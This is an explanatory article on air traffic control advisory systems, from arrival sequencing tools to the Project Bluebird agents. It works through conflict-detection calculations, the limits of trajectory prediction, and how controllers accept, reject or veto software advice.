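# Active advisory systems for air traffic controllers and the observability of their decisions

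## Air traffic controllers, separation and the step from alerts to advice

An active advisory system for air traffic control is software that works out a specific control action, such as a turn, a new level or a speed, and proposes it to a controller, who may accept, change or reject it. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began work on such tools in the 1980s. A tool's usefulness depends partly on how good its proposals are and partly on observability, which is how well a person can tell, in time to act, what the software is doing, what information it is using and what it will do next. A controller who can't tell these things has little choice but to follow the advice blindly or ignore it.

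### Sectors and the people who work them

Controlled airspace is divided into sectors, blocks of airspace with set boundaries, each with its own controller or small team. In a European en-route centre, which handles traffic between airports, two people usually share a sector. The tactical controller watches the radar picture and talks to the pilots. The planning controller looks further ahead and agrees with neighbouring sectors how each aircraft will enter and leave. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by staff of the British air traffic control company NATS, explains that each agreement fixes the point where one sector transfers the aircraft to the next and the level it will be at. Every aircraft needs one agreement to enter the sector and another to leave it.

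American centres split the work between a lead controller and an associate. GAO's *Free Flight Tools Show Promise, but Implementation Challenges Remain* (2001), a report by the investigative office of the US Congress, describes the older routine. The associate looked for possible conflicts, wrote notes on the paper strips that carried each flight's details, and passed the strips to the lead controller, who typed the changes into the computer.

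Around a busy airport, the jobs have other names. At Dallas/Fort Worth in 1996, "feeder" controllers merged the streams of arriving aircraft, and "final" controllers then guided each aircraft onto the approach to a particular runway, according to *The Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) Human Factors Operational Assessment* (Lee and Sanford, 1998). The controllers reported talking to each aircraft 3.8 times on average, so they had about four transmissions in which to line it up.

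Traffic managers manage the flow of aircraft rather than separating them. They work out how many aircraft are heading for an airport, how many it can land, and in what order they should arrive. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) explains that NASA's Traffic Management Advisor, a tool for this work, starts scheduling an arrival about 200 miles or 45 minutes from final approach. The FAA's planned SMART platform is also meant for traffic managers and would help them find congestion earlier, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* (2026).

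### Separation, clearances and readback

The controller's first duty is to maintain the separation minimum, the smallest permitted distance between two aircraft. In NATS's basic course for trainees, this is 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) laterally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) vertically. Either is enough, so one aircraft can pass directly over another if they are 1,000 feet apart. Other minima apply near the runway, because an aircraft leaves turbulent air in its wake and the distance the next one needs depends on the size of both.

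A conflict is a loss of the separation minimum that is predicted to happen if nothing changes. NATS trainees learn to go beyond the minimum and aim for ensured separation, which would hold even if the controller gave no further instructions.

Controllers can resolve a conflict by changing an aircraft's direction, level or speed, according to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025). Carvell and colleagues illustrate the first two with a pair of flights, BAW123 and AEU666. In one picture the two are in conflict, and the controller climbs BAW123 only to a level 1,000 feet below AEU666. In another, AEU666 is in the way of BAW123's climb, so the controller turns AEU666 to pass behind BAW123, which can then climb. The survey notes that a controller may also give several instructions to several aircraft, so even a conflict that looks simple can have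 many acceptable solutions.

A clearance is an instruction or authorisation that a controller gives a pilot. Over the radio, it is a short sentence in standard wording, with the aircraft's call sign followed by the heading, level or speed. The pilot reads back the important parts, and the controller corrects any mistake, such as a misheard number. The readback offers much less protection against a clearance that was wrong from the start, such as one based on mistaken computer advice, because the pilot will probably repeat it accurately.

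Controllers using NASA's arrival tools in the 1990s still had to say each clearance aloud. The National Research Council panel thought this also made them more likely to think about the clearance than if they could send it by data link with one keystroke.

### Three kinds of help

Computers already help controllers with conflicts, mostly without proposing what to do about them.

The simplest form of help is an alert. Short-term conflict alert, a standard function of radar systems, projects each aircraft's movement forward and warns the controller if two are about to come too close. It projects only about two minutes ahead, because predictions become less accurate further into the future and a longer projection would produce more false alarms. In the case of BAW123 and AEU666, the alert would only mark the two flights on the screen, and the controller would have to find a remedy quickly.

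(The collision-avoidance equipment in the cockpit, TCAS, does name a remedy. It gives the pilots a TCAS resolution advisory to climb or descend. A controller who steps in at this late stage will normally use a turn, which can't contradict it.)

Forecasting tools give the controller more time. NATS introduced one, iFACTS, at its Swanwick centre in 2011. It predicts each aircraft's path from radar, weather data, a model of how the aircraft flies and the instructions the controller has entered. It shows medium-term conflicts and monitors whether aircraft are conforming to their instructions. The controller can try out a level, heading or speed and see the predicted separation before speaking to the pilot. A similar American tool, the User Request Evaluation Tool, forecast up to 20 minutes ahead and calculated the consequences of a change before the controller made it. Users told GAO that it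 cut the keystrokes needed to amend a flight plan from more than 30 to three.

With tools like these, the controller still has to come up with an idea, such as climbing BAW123, before the software can show whether it works. In practice, the distinction between checking an idea and suggesting one is a little unclear. If a controller tries three levels and only one is clear, the software has more or less picked the answer. But the controller chose what to try and knows what problem the climb was meant to solve.

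With active advice, the software first proposes an action, such as "climb BAW123 to this level", and the controller then has to work backwards to judge whether it makes sense. On the ten-step scale of automation in the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), this is the fourth step, where the computer suggests a single action.

### From a landing order to a heading

The step to advice is easiest to follow in tools for arriving traffic, because designers took it a bit at a time.

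COMPAS, a planning aid developed by the German Aerospace Research Establishment, is the earliest system described here to enter regular use. It went into operation at Frankfurt in 1991. It used flight plans and radar to calculate when each aircraft would arrive, allowing for aircraft performance and wake separation, and set up a landing sequence. The controller saw a timeline of arrivals with a letter beside each aircraft. X meant expedite by up to two minutes, O meant do nothing, R meant delay by up to four minutes, and H meant hold for longer than that. The National Research Council reports that COMPAS reduced planning and coordination work in operation, but gives no figures.

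An R beside a flight is incomplete advice. It gives the amount of time the flight should lose, but the controller must still decide whether to slow the aircraft or lengthen its route.

NASA's Final Approach Spacing Tool (FAST) was meant to cover that part too. *Development of a Closed-Loop Testing Method* (Robinson and Isaacson, 2002) describes four kinds of advice in the original concept: runway, landing sequence, heading and speed. NASA had FAST in a simulator by 1990 (Davis, Erzberger and Green, 1990, *Simulator Evaluation of the Final Approach Spacing Tool*). The developers then split it to get something into service sooner. Passive FAST would give only the runway and landing sequence, while Active FAST would add headings and speeds, and later altitudes.

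In a six-month trial in 1996, controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth used Passive FAST in 25 arrival rushes, and observers watched another 12 without it for comparison. Its advice appeared in the block of text that follows each aircraft across the radar screen. One line showed the sequence number and, if the software recommended a runway other than the usual one, that runway. The runway stayed on display until the controller accepted or rejected it with a keyboard entry.

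The tool was meant to allow more landings for the same effort, and the results were good. The National Research Council puts the improvement in traffic flow at 13 percent, and Lee and Sanford found that controllers' reported workload stayed about the same. Controllers rated the tool's acceptability at 7.82 out of 10, which on that scale means an acceptable system with "mildly unpleasant deficiencies".

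That rating should carry less weight because, apart from two stand-ins, it came from a team of eight controllers and a supervisor who had helped refine the software, the questionnaires and the rating scale itself. They knew the tool far better than an ordinary controller new to it would, and they had presumably grown fond of parts of it. The workload finding also comes from their own reports.

Observers did record some changes in how controllers worked. Controllers talked to each other more about runways, sequences and spacing, as might be expected with new numbers on the screen and researchers watching them. "Point-outs", where one controller arranges to take an aircraft through a colleague's airspace, happened half as often.

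Controllers disagreed with some of the sequences even in the passive version, which gave only the easier half of the advice. Lee and Sanford suggest that this was because controllers judged the order by the traffic in view, while the software also counted traffic they were not looking at. A sequence that looked wrong to one controller could therefore be right for the airport as a whole, or it could simply be wrong. The display gave a number without a reason, so the controller had no easy way to tell which.

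The FAA planned to put passive FAST in six terminal facilities. GAO lists a prototype at Dallas/Fort Worth from February 1999 and an installation at Atlanta in March 2001, but by August 2001 the FAA had decided not to take the tool into the second phase of its programme, and in September it stopped work on it. *Free Flight Phase 1 Technologies* (2001), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, blames the FAA and NASA for misjudging how mature the technology was. The prototype's software was written around the airspace at Dallas and could not easily be adapted to the runway layouts, restrictions and local practices of other airports. The code for passive FAST and the Traffic Management Advisor together doubled from 832,000 lines in December 1999 to 1,665,000 in June 2001, not counting the work of customising it for each site.

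The auditors also note that the tool had become controversial with controllers. The replacement the FAA had in mind would have kept the runway assignments, on a separate monitor beside the radar display, and dropped the landing sequence, which was the advice the friendly team at Dallas had complained about.

The 13 percent figure comes from a single airport, the one the software was built for. In May 2001 the FAA set capacity goals of 3 to 5 percent for passive FAST and the Traffic Management Advisor, and preliminary data showed that the two tools had met some of them. A planner in 2001 would have done better to expect 3 to 5 percent at other airports.

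Active FAST was still under development in 2002. In Robinson and Isaacson's examples of its advice, flight AAL1472 was to turn right to heading 090 at a blue diamond on the radar map, EGF124 was to slow to 170 knots at an orange dot, and AAL2084 was to descend to 2,300 feet at a yellow square. The map marks these positions because this kind of advice quickly goes out of date. An aircraft at 180 knots covers a nautical mile every 20 seconds, so a heading that works at the diamond may not work if the controller is busy with another aircraft and gives the instruction half a minute late. A landing sequence is much less affected by such a delay.

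Active FAST was also harder to test. NASA could run passive FAST alongside live traffic, with nobody following its advice, and compare its landing sequence with what happened. But a heading can only be judged if the aircraft has followed the plan up to that point. Robinson and Isaacson's results for active FAST came from a simulation of 42 aircraft bound for one runway, with no controllers or pilots, in which the software flew every aircraft exactly along its own predicted path. The paper therefore has no results for active FAST comparable to those from the Dallas trial.

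### What counts as active advice

Carvell and colleagues write that today's tools find possible conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". How does that fit with Frankfurt in 1991 and Dallas in 1996?

The claim looks too broad for air traffic control as a whole. Besides the older systems, there is Terminal Sequencing and Spacing, which came out of the same line of research. Bienert, Borade and colleagues tested its displays in a human-in-the-loop simulation (real people working simulated traffic). They list speed advisories, which are suggestions of what to do, among its features, along with runway assignments and sequence numbers. They also say the FAA was introducing the system at the time. NASA (2019) gave a plan for national deployment to start at Denver in 2020, but this does not show that the system went into use.

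The sentence is much more accurate if it refers to tactical conflict resolution, which seems to be the intended meaning. The paper concerns area control, the en-route work of keeping crossing, climbing and descending aircraft apart. Conflict-resolution advice is still mostly a research subject, and the closest example of decision automation the paper gives for area control is ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype that was not yet in operation. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* reports that in 1969 an American advisory committee wanted highly automated systems working between 1995 and 2020, with machines doing 75 to 80 percent of the tasks.

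Arrival sequencing is probably an easier place to start than en-route conflicts. The aircraft are all heading for the same few runways, and minutes of delay are an obvious measure of success. A poor landing order usually wastes time, and the controller still has to keep the aircraft apart whatever the order. In an en-route conflict, the advice is about how to keep the aircraft apart, and the controller may well have had a different solution in mind.

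The two problems overlap. Active FAST had to resolve conflicts between aircraft to deliver its landing sequence. Another NASA arrival tool, the Descent Advisor, searched for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and proposed changes to speed and altitude, then a sideways manoeuvre if those failed. So a controller could get conflict-resolution advice from a tool officially meant for arrivals.

"Active advisory" has no standard meaning. NASA used "active" to set headings, speeds and altitudes apart from the "passive" runway and sequence, while other writers speak of decision-support tools or resolution advisories and draw the line elsewhere or not at all. Here an active advisory system is one that proposes a specific control action to a controller, whether the purpose is to resolve a conflict or to space arrivals. An advisory is one such proposed action. The definition sorts the systems above like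 this:

| System | What the controller gets | What the controller must still work out | Active advisory system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alert | A warning about two aircraft | The whole remedy | No |
| iFACTS | Predicted paths and conflicts, and the effect of a change the controller tries | Which change to try | No |
| COMPAS | A landing order and the time to gain or lose | How to gain or lose it | No, though H for "hold" comes close |
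| Passive FAST | A runway and a place in the landing order | The turns, levels and speeds | No |
| Terminal Sequencing and Spacing | A runway, a place in the order and a speed | Any turn or change of level | Yes, for speeds |
| Active FAST | A heading, speed or altitude, and where to issue it | Whether to issue it | Yes |

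## How an advisory is computed

To produce an advisory such as "turn left 10 degrees", the software establishes where the aircraft are, predicts where they will go, finds a conflict, tries out remedies and picks one to put on the screen. Bad advice can come from a poor choice of remedy or from a wrong number early in the calculation, and a controller looking at the finished advice can't easily tell which.

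Much of the recent published detail comes from Project Bluebird, a British research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It builds experimental programs, or "agents", that control simulated aircraft. The agents don't yet advise controllers on live traffic.

### From radar to a predicted path

The computation starts with surveillance and flight-plan data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) lists the data that its digital twin of London's en-route airspace takes from NATS's systems. A digital twin is a simulation fitted to operational data from a particular airspace. A tracking system combines several kinds of radar data with the positions that aircraft broadcast, and gives each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed about every six seconds. Another system supplies flight plans, the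 agreements between sectors and the clearances that controllers have issued. New wind forecasts come every three hours.

Radar shows how an aircraft is moving now, but its path over the next ten minutes depends a lot on what its pilots intend to do. An aircraft in level flight may have a clearance to climb, or its route may turn five miles ahead. A trajectory predictor, such as the one in iFACTS, therefore uses clearances and the forecast wind as well as radar. Eurocontrol's BADA is the industry-standard model of how each type of aircraft flies.

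Descents are the hardest part to predict because airline and airspace procedures vary widely. Pepper and colleagues compared predictions for the Boeing 737-800, the most common aircraft in their airspace, with a week of real traffic from July 2019. BADA's descent rates were wrong by 1,009 feet per minute on average. A version the team fitted to local flights reduced the error to 566 feet per minute, which over two minutes still adds up to more than the 1,000-foot separation minimum. The airspeed errors were much less serious, at 23 knots for BADA and 17 for the fitted version.

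### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

Conflict detection compares the predicted paths in pairs. In a simple case, two aircraft are flying level at 30,000 feet with no wind, both at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft A is flying east, 40 miles from the point where their tracks cross, and aircraft B is flying north, 43 miles from it.

A and B will pass less than three miles apart. B will be three miles short of the crossing when A gets there, and the distance between them will keep shrinking for another 11 seconds.

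The usual method is to treat A as fixed and look at B's movement relative to it. Write r for B's position relative to A, and v for B's velocity relative to A. The time to closest approach, T, and the distance at that moment, D, are:

T = −(r · v) / (v · v)

D = |r + vT|

The dot means "multiply the two east parts, multiply the two north parts, and add the results". The bars mean the length of the line. With east first and north second, r is (40, −43) miles and v is (−8, 8) miles a minute. Then r · v = −320 − 344 = −664, v · v = 64 + 64 = 128, and T = 664/128, or 5.2 minutes. By then B's position relative to A is (−1.5, −1.5) miles, so D is about 2.1 miles.

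The aircraft lose the 5-mile minimum slightly earlier. Their relative speed, |v|, is 11.3 miles a minute, so the distance falls to 5 miles at:

T − √(5² − D²) / |v| = 5.19 − 4.53/11.3 = 4.79 minutes

The aircraft then stay too close for about 48 seconds. Short-term conflict alert would not show anything yet, but a system with a longer forecast can warn the controller now, which leaves just under five minutes to decide, give the instruction and hear the readback.

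If T is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart. The formula assumes that both aircraft fly in straight lines at steady speeds. For paths that bend or climb, software can project the aircraft's positions forward in small steps and check the distance and height difference at each one.

### Trying a turn and a climb

The system next finds candidate actions. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, estimate that a single aircraft has over 100 possible actions, and probably close to 200. These include 72 headings in steps of five degrees and at least 12 relative turns, as well as routes, speeds and levels.

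Each candidate goes through the same calculation with a new velocity. Since A will cross first, the natural turn is to send B left, behind A. These results assume that B responds instantly:

| Candidate | Closest distance to A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.1 miles | Conflict |
| B turns left 5 degrees | 4.7 miles | Still a conflict, just |
| B turns left 10 degrees | 7.2 miles | Clear, passing behind A |
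| B turns right 10 degrees | 3.0 miles | Conflict, with B now passing in front |
| B climbs to 31,000 feet | 2.1 miles, but 1,000 feet above | Clear |

The 10-degree left turn works, but it lengthens B's route, and the controller must give a second clearance to bring B back. The climb avoids both. At 2,000 feet per minute it takes 30 seconds. A heavy aircraft that climbs at only 500 feet per minute needs two minutes, which works if it starts within the next 2.8 minutes.

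So far the calculation has involved only A and B. Suppose aircraft C is at 31,000 feet, ten miles ahead of B on the same track and 30 knots slower. Once B has climbed, it gains half a mile on C every minute, and after ten minutes the gap is down to the 5-mile minimum. A system that predicted only eight minutes ahead would approve the climb. The software also has to check procedures. If the next sector's controller expects B at 30,000 feet, B will have to descend later or the two sectors will have to agree on a new altitude.

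*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of an agent, Mallard, that carries out this whole process. Mallard starts with an efficient plan for every aircraft and simulates the next hour. It then takes the earliest conflict and classifies it as one of 36 types, based on how the two aircraft are moving vertically, the angle between their tracks and which one is faster. Each type has its own ranked list of manoeuvres. Mallard inserts the top manoeuvre into the plans and simulates the whole sector again. If this creates a new conflict, such as B catching up with C, Mallard tries to fix that too, up to a limit of three fixes in a row. After that it backs up and tries something else.

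Mallard accepts the first complete plan that works, even if a better one is further down the list, so its choice depends heavily on the list's order. That order comes from the designers and the controllers they consulted. In the general list, a descent comes before a climb. If no plan works, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller, which Kent and colleagues count as a failure in their tests. They have built only parts of the design and tried it on a few simple scenarios.

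Other systems rank by a score, which might combine extra distance, fuel and the number of clearances. The designer has to decide how much each of these counts. Controllers also differ in how much room they like to leave, and *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) recommends adjusting the target separation distance for each person. The 10-degree turn is the smallest in the table that meets a 5-mile target, but an 8-mile target would require B to turn 15 degrees, which gives 9.8 miles of separation.

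The display then has to show the chosen action in words that a controller can say on the radio. It also has to keep up with the traffic, so Mallard repeats its cycle every few seconds and ties later clearances to conditions, such as "when lateral separation exceeds 5 nautical miles", rather than to clock times. If the wind slows an aircraft, the condition is simply met later.

### Hawk, Falcon and a learning agent

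Project Bluebird has tried several quite different ways of choosing the action. They differ in what the software could show a person afterwards, because it can only show reasons or plans that exist in the program.

**Hawk** uses expert rules arranged in a decision tree. Its developers built the tree from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training materials, according to Carvell and colleagues' paper on testing the agents. One set of rules covers safety and conflicts. The other is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising levels. For instance, when two aircraft need to swap levels, Hawk can turn both so that they pass each other safely while one climbs and the other descends.

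Both the rule that Hawk applied and the aircraft that triggered it can be shown. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), Hawk marked every aircraft that it treated as a risk to the one it was controlling. In one case, it marked an aircraft because of a faster one behind it, and controllers could see that this was too cautious. The speed difference was 12 knots, so the gap was closing by one mile every five minutes.

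But Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next clearance. If it turned B left, it could not show where B would rejoin its route, because it would not have computed that. Any return path drawn on the screen would be a guess from another source. Rules like these are also based on the assumption that a standard manoeuvre is safe in a familiar situation, but Kent and colleagues point out that fixing one conflict this way can create a worse one further along.

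**Falcon** plans each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and levels, then adjusts the plan with an evolutionary search called CMA-ES. Roughly, the search generates a batch of slightly different plans, scores them, and concentrates the next batch around the better ones. Plans must be safe and meet the agreed exit conditions, and among those that do, Falcon looks for efficient ones. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon finds the traffic that affects it, then the traffic that affects those aircraft, and optimises the plans for the whole group together.

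Falcon can show the complete path for A and B, the points where it would issue clearances, and the other aircraft it took into account. It could also show the scores of the plans it rejected, if the designers had it save them. It would be much harder to explain why a waypoint is in one place and not a mile further on, except that the score was better. A search for efficiency will also tend to favour the smallest detour that keeps the aircraft apart, whereas a controller would probably give a round number with some room to spare. In the tests, Hawk's solutions looked more like the techniques controllers are taught and got better grades for controlling.

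Since Falcon solves for the group, a controller who rejects B's turn may also invalidate the plan for A. The display would have to make this clear.

**The reinforcement-learning agent** learns to resolve conflicts by trial and error in simulation. It has no written rules for resolving them and makes no explicit plan. The action-stacking paper describes a version that steers two aircraft at the same level, making one decision every six seconds.

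At each step the agent receives ten numbers, called the state. Four describe each of the two aircraft: the turn needed to face the next waypoint, the turn needed to face the one after that, the distance from the centre of the route and the time since the last instruction. The other two give the direction and distance from one aircraft to the other. The state does not include wind or speed. The agent can then do nothing or turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, so it has five possible actions.

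The reward is a number that tells the agent how well things are going. During the flight it consists entirely of penalties:

- **Route:** exp(−(d/6)²) − 1, where d is the distance in miles from the centre of the route. Being one mile off costs 0.03, and ten miles off costs 0.94.
- **Instructions:** n/10 − 1, where n is the number of steps since the last instruction. The penalty fades to zero after ten steps, or one minute.
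- **Safety:** (s/150 − 1) × exp(−(m/5)²), where s is the current distance between the aircraft in miles and m is the smallest distance predicted. It applies when s is below 150.

For A and B, s is 58.7 miles and m is 2.1, so the safety penalty is 0.51. Turning B left 10 degrees raises m to 7.2 and cuts the penalty to 0.08. If m were exactly 5 miles, the penalty would still be 0.22, so the agent gains from leaving more than the minimum separation. In the total, safety has twice the weight of the route, and instructions have 0.3 times the weight of the route. The agent gets bonuses at the end for leaving the sector correctly, staying inside its boundaries and giving each aircraft fewer than 30 instructions.

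Two neural networks learn from this. The policy network turns the state into a probability for each action. The value network estimates how much reward is still to come. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than that estimate and less likely if it turns out worse. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much the policy can change at once.

A controller would not want to say "turn right 10 degrees" seven times, so the software uses "action-stacking". It holds the aircraft's position fixed, updates its commanded heading and reruns the policy until it stops turning that aircraft the same way. The software then adds up the turns, so the controller would see a single turn of 70 degrees.

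In 100 test runs with two aircraft that had to avoid each other, the stacked agent lost separation once. A version that chose among 37 actions lost it nine times. The stacked agent also gave an average of 81 instructions per half-hour run, or one every 22 seconds for only two aircraft. That is well above the limit in its reward and far too many for a real sector. The published tests involve at most two aircraft and don't combine climbs with conflict avoidance.

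What could this agent show? *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study about assuring such a system, suggests the value estimate, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are, and an analysis of the reward terms. (The case imagines a future trial, and says that the agent has passed NATS's basic assessment. The published test rounds cover only Hawk and Falcon, and neither passed on safety.)

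These signals are useful to developers, but I doubt they would help a controller much on their own. A fall in the value estimate could mean that a conflict is developing, or just that B has drifted off its route. The reward terms show what the designers encouraged in training, but not why the network produced this turn. A separate calculation could show that the turn leaves 7.2 miles of separation, which would help the controller check the advice but would not explain where it came from.

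Cocchioni and colleagues argue that learned solutions are generally less predictable than conventional algorithms because they work with probabilities. A designer can reduce the problem by freezing the policy and always taking the most probable action, so that the same state always gives the same advice. But a small change in the state could still switch the advice from left to right, and it is hard to tell from the network when that will happen.

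### Why a miss distance is not ensured separation

A predicted miss distance above 5 miles may rely on an instruction that nobody has given yet, so it doesn't ensure separation.

Suppose the software plans to turn B left 10 degrees in two minutes. The predicted miss distance with the turn is 5.3 miles, so the plan passes a simple check against the minimum. But until the controller gives that instruction, the aircraft are still on course to pass 2.1 miles apart, and they will do so if the radio fails or the controller gets busy elsewhere.

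The assessors of Hawk and Falcon objected to this. They found no losses of separation in Falcon's exercises, but "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". In Hawk's, they listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance where the headings came too late. A count of actual losses would have missed these problems. Carvell and colleagues explain that the standard also covers uncertainty in the weather and in how quickly pilots respond.

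Turning B now is better, since A and B stay apart without another instruction. But B is then on an open-ended heading. If its route runs down the middle of an airway 20 miles wide, B will leave the airway after about seven minutes unless somebody turns it back, and there may be other traffic outside. The controller can leave the climb to 31,000 feet alone for longer, provided C isn't in the way.

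Mallard is designed to simulate each plan with different winds and slow pilots, and to check what would happen if all instructions stopped for 15 minutes. It can do this partly because it works in airspace with fixed lanes. Parallel lanes are 7 miles apart and each aircraft should stay within 1 mile of its lane, so aircraft in neighboring lanes remain at least 5 miles apart even if the radio fails. Ordinary airspace doesn't offer that protection. Simulations are also limited to the situations someone included in them.

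### How the calculation goes wrong

The 10-degree turn gives a miss distance of 7.2 miles, 2.2 more than required. If A meets a headwind 20 knots stronger than forecast but B, nearly 60 miles away, does not, A arrives later and the miss distance falls to 6.2 miles. If B's pilot also starts the turn a minute late, it falls to 5.2. Even with a perfect wind forecast, the turn no longer provides the required separation if it starts more than about two and a quarter minutes late.

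(A wind error that affects both aircraft equally may do no harm. If they are both flying fixed headings, it carries them along together and the distance between them stays the same.)

The digital twin reproduces some of this. Agents receive the forecast wind, while a different "true" wind can move the aircraft. A simulated pilot can respond late or misunderstand an instruction. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor doesn't yet use live radar tracks to learn how each aircraft is performing, so it treats two 737-800s the same even if one is much heavier.

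An outdated plan can cause more trouble than a bad forecast. Suppose the controller has already resolved the conflict by turning A right 20 degrees, so that it will pass behind B at a distance of 8.1 miles, but hasn't entered the turn in the computer. The software still predicts that A will fly straight ahead, and advises turning B left 10 degrees. If the controller accepts, the aircraft will pass 3.0 miles apart. The advice was right for the old plan, but it undoes the controller's solution. Radar will eventually show that A is turning, but the software then has to determine whether A has a new clearance or is just following a bend in its route.

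Similarly, if C disappears from the surveillance data, the climb to 31,000 feet looks like the best option. According to the case study on the reinforcement-learning agent, a radar gap or stale flight plan could make the agent's advice unreliable with no obvious sign to the controller. Running the simulation again before showing the advice won't catch the mistake, because C is missing from the simulation too.

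## How acceptance, override and delegation work

If aircraft C is missing from the data, the software will advise that B climb to 31,000 feet, and the controller has to reject the advice. The controller can do that only with enough time to notice the problem and another instruction to give B. Systems differ a lot in how much time and how many alternatives they give the controller, even when their makers all promise that humans make the decisions.

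### From the screen to the pilot

Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, write that a controller must be able to accept, reject or modify a suggestion. Controllers can also ignore an advisory, or leave it until it no longer works. For "climb B to 31,000 feet", the options look like this:

| Response | What B's pilot hears | What the software should do next |
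|---|---|---|
| Accept | The climb, as advised | Add the climb to B's predicted path and check that B starts climbing |
| Modify, say to 32,000 feet | The controller's version | Check the new level against other traffic, then do the same |
| Reject | Nothing, or a different clearance | Keep showing the conflict, but stop proposing this climb |
| Ignore | Nothing | Keep showing the conflict and keep the advice up to date |
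| Let it expire | Nothing | Remove the climb and find something that still works |

After accepting an advisory, the controller still has to issue the clearance. Suppose the controller presses "accept" and another pilot calls before the controller can speak to B. If the software has already added the climb to B's path, the screen shows no conflict while B is still flying at 30,000 feet. Marking the climb as pending until B responds would be safer. For the next stage, TAPAS, a European research project that tested automation with Spanish controllers, had a component that compared each aircraft's actual path with the one the system had prescribed (Valle, Lema and colleagues, *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*).

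An agent like Mallard, which repeats its calculation every few seconds, would propose the same climb again almost immediately after a rejection unless its designers made it store the refusal. They would also have to decide how long a refusal lasts. A climb refused because of C may be fine in five minutes, but one refused because the next sector's controller wants B at 30,000 feet won't be. A plain "reject" button doesn't distinguish the two reasons, and choosing from a menu takes time that the controller may not have.

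Some advice can't be modified. TAPAS also tested a tool for traffic managers that resolved sector overloads a day ahead. It solved all the overloads together, so users had to implement the whole solution or none of it. Falcon's plans for groups of aircraft would have a similar problem.

Silence is the most ambiguous response to an advisory, because the controller may have missed it, may have seen it and disagreed, or may be planning to act on it after finishing with another aircraft.

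### Voice and data link

After giving a clearance by radio, the controller still has to enter it in the computer, or the software keeps using the old plan.

With data link, which sends text messages to the cockpit, the "accept" button can also transmit the clearance. The software then has an exact record of what it sent, but the National Research Council panel expected controllers to think less when pressing a key than when speaking.

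Data link also allows a more thorough check than a readback. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* describes the checks planned for ARGOS, the prototype at Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre. After sending a new level, the ground system checks the altitude the crew has selected, which the aircraft reports automatically. After a route change, it checks the path that the aircraft's computer predicts. For a new transponder code, it checks the code the aircraft transmits.

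Like a readback, these checks would catch a pilot who entered 32,000 feet instead of 31,000, but not an instruction to climb towards C that the pilot followed accurately.

### Eighteen seconds to decide

If nobody acts, A and B lose the 5-mile separation minimum after 4.8 minutes. Suppose B climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, so it needs one minute to get far enough above A. Allow another 30 seconds for the radio call, the readback and the pilot's response. (The 30 seconds is an assumption, and a busy frequency could easily make it longer.) The latest moment to decide is then:

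4.8 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.3 minutes

If the advisory appears at 3 minutes, the controller has 18 seconds to notice it, work out which conflict it is meant to solve, look for traffic at 31,000 feet and decide.

Other remedies have other deadlines. These use the same 30 seconds and assume that B turns instantly, so the times for turns are slightly generous:

| Instruction to B | Latest moment to decide |
|---|---|
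| Turn left 10 degrees | 1.8 minutes |
| Climb at 500 feet per minute | 2.3 minutes |
| Turn left 15 degrees | 2.7 minutes |
| Turn left 20 degrees | 3.2 minutes |
| Climb at 1,000 feet per minute | 3.3 minutes |
| Turn left 30 degrees | 3.7 minutes |
| Climb at 2,000 feet per minute | 3.8 minutes |

At 3 minutes, the 10-degree turn is no longer available because, with the 30-second delay, it would leave only 3.8 miles between the aircraft. If B is heavy and climbs at 500 feet per minute, the climb is also about 40 seconds too late, but software that assumed a typical climb rate would still advise it.

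The table also shows how time spent on a rejected advisory reduces the controller's options. Suppose the controller considers the climb for 15 seconds, notices C and rejects the advisory. By then, at 3.25 minutes, a 20-degree turn is also too late. B needs a turn of at least 25 degrees, and the controller has about 15 seconds left to decide on it. If the same advisory had appeared at one minute, the controller could have rejected it, thought for another half a minute and still used the 10-degree turn.

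A slow data feed can use up the time before the controller sees anything. In the TAPAS trials, the conflict-resolution software received radar tracks and flight plans every 30 seconds. If a conflict became detectable just after one update, the software had to wait almost 30 seconds for the next, which is longer than the whole 18 seconds. Valle and colleagues report that lead times in their trials were often very short, although the software looked ten minutes ahead.

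Showing everything earlier would cause more false alarms. But given the budget, each advisory should probably carry its own deadline. "Climb B, decide by 3.3 minutes" is more useful than "climb B", and the software can remove the advice from the screen when the deadline passes.

### Approval before action, or a veto

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the software acts only after the controller approves. In a veto arrangement, it announces an action and carries it out after a time limit unless the controller objects. Both let the controller refuse, so it's easy to describe them in the same words, but only the veto arrangement lets the software act when the controller is too busy to respond.

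In the earlier case, the controller turned A but never entered the turn in the computer, so the software's advice for B would undo the turn's effect. If the advice needs approval and the controller is too busy to give it, B flies straight on and passes A safely. If the advice takes effect unless vetoed, a controller too busy to respond has allowed B to turn into conflict with A.

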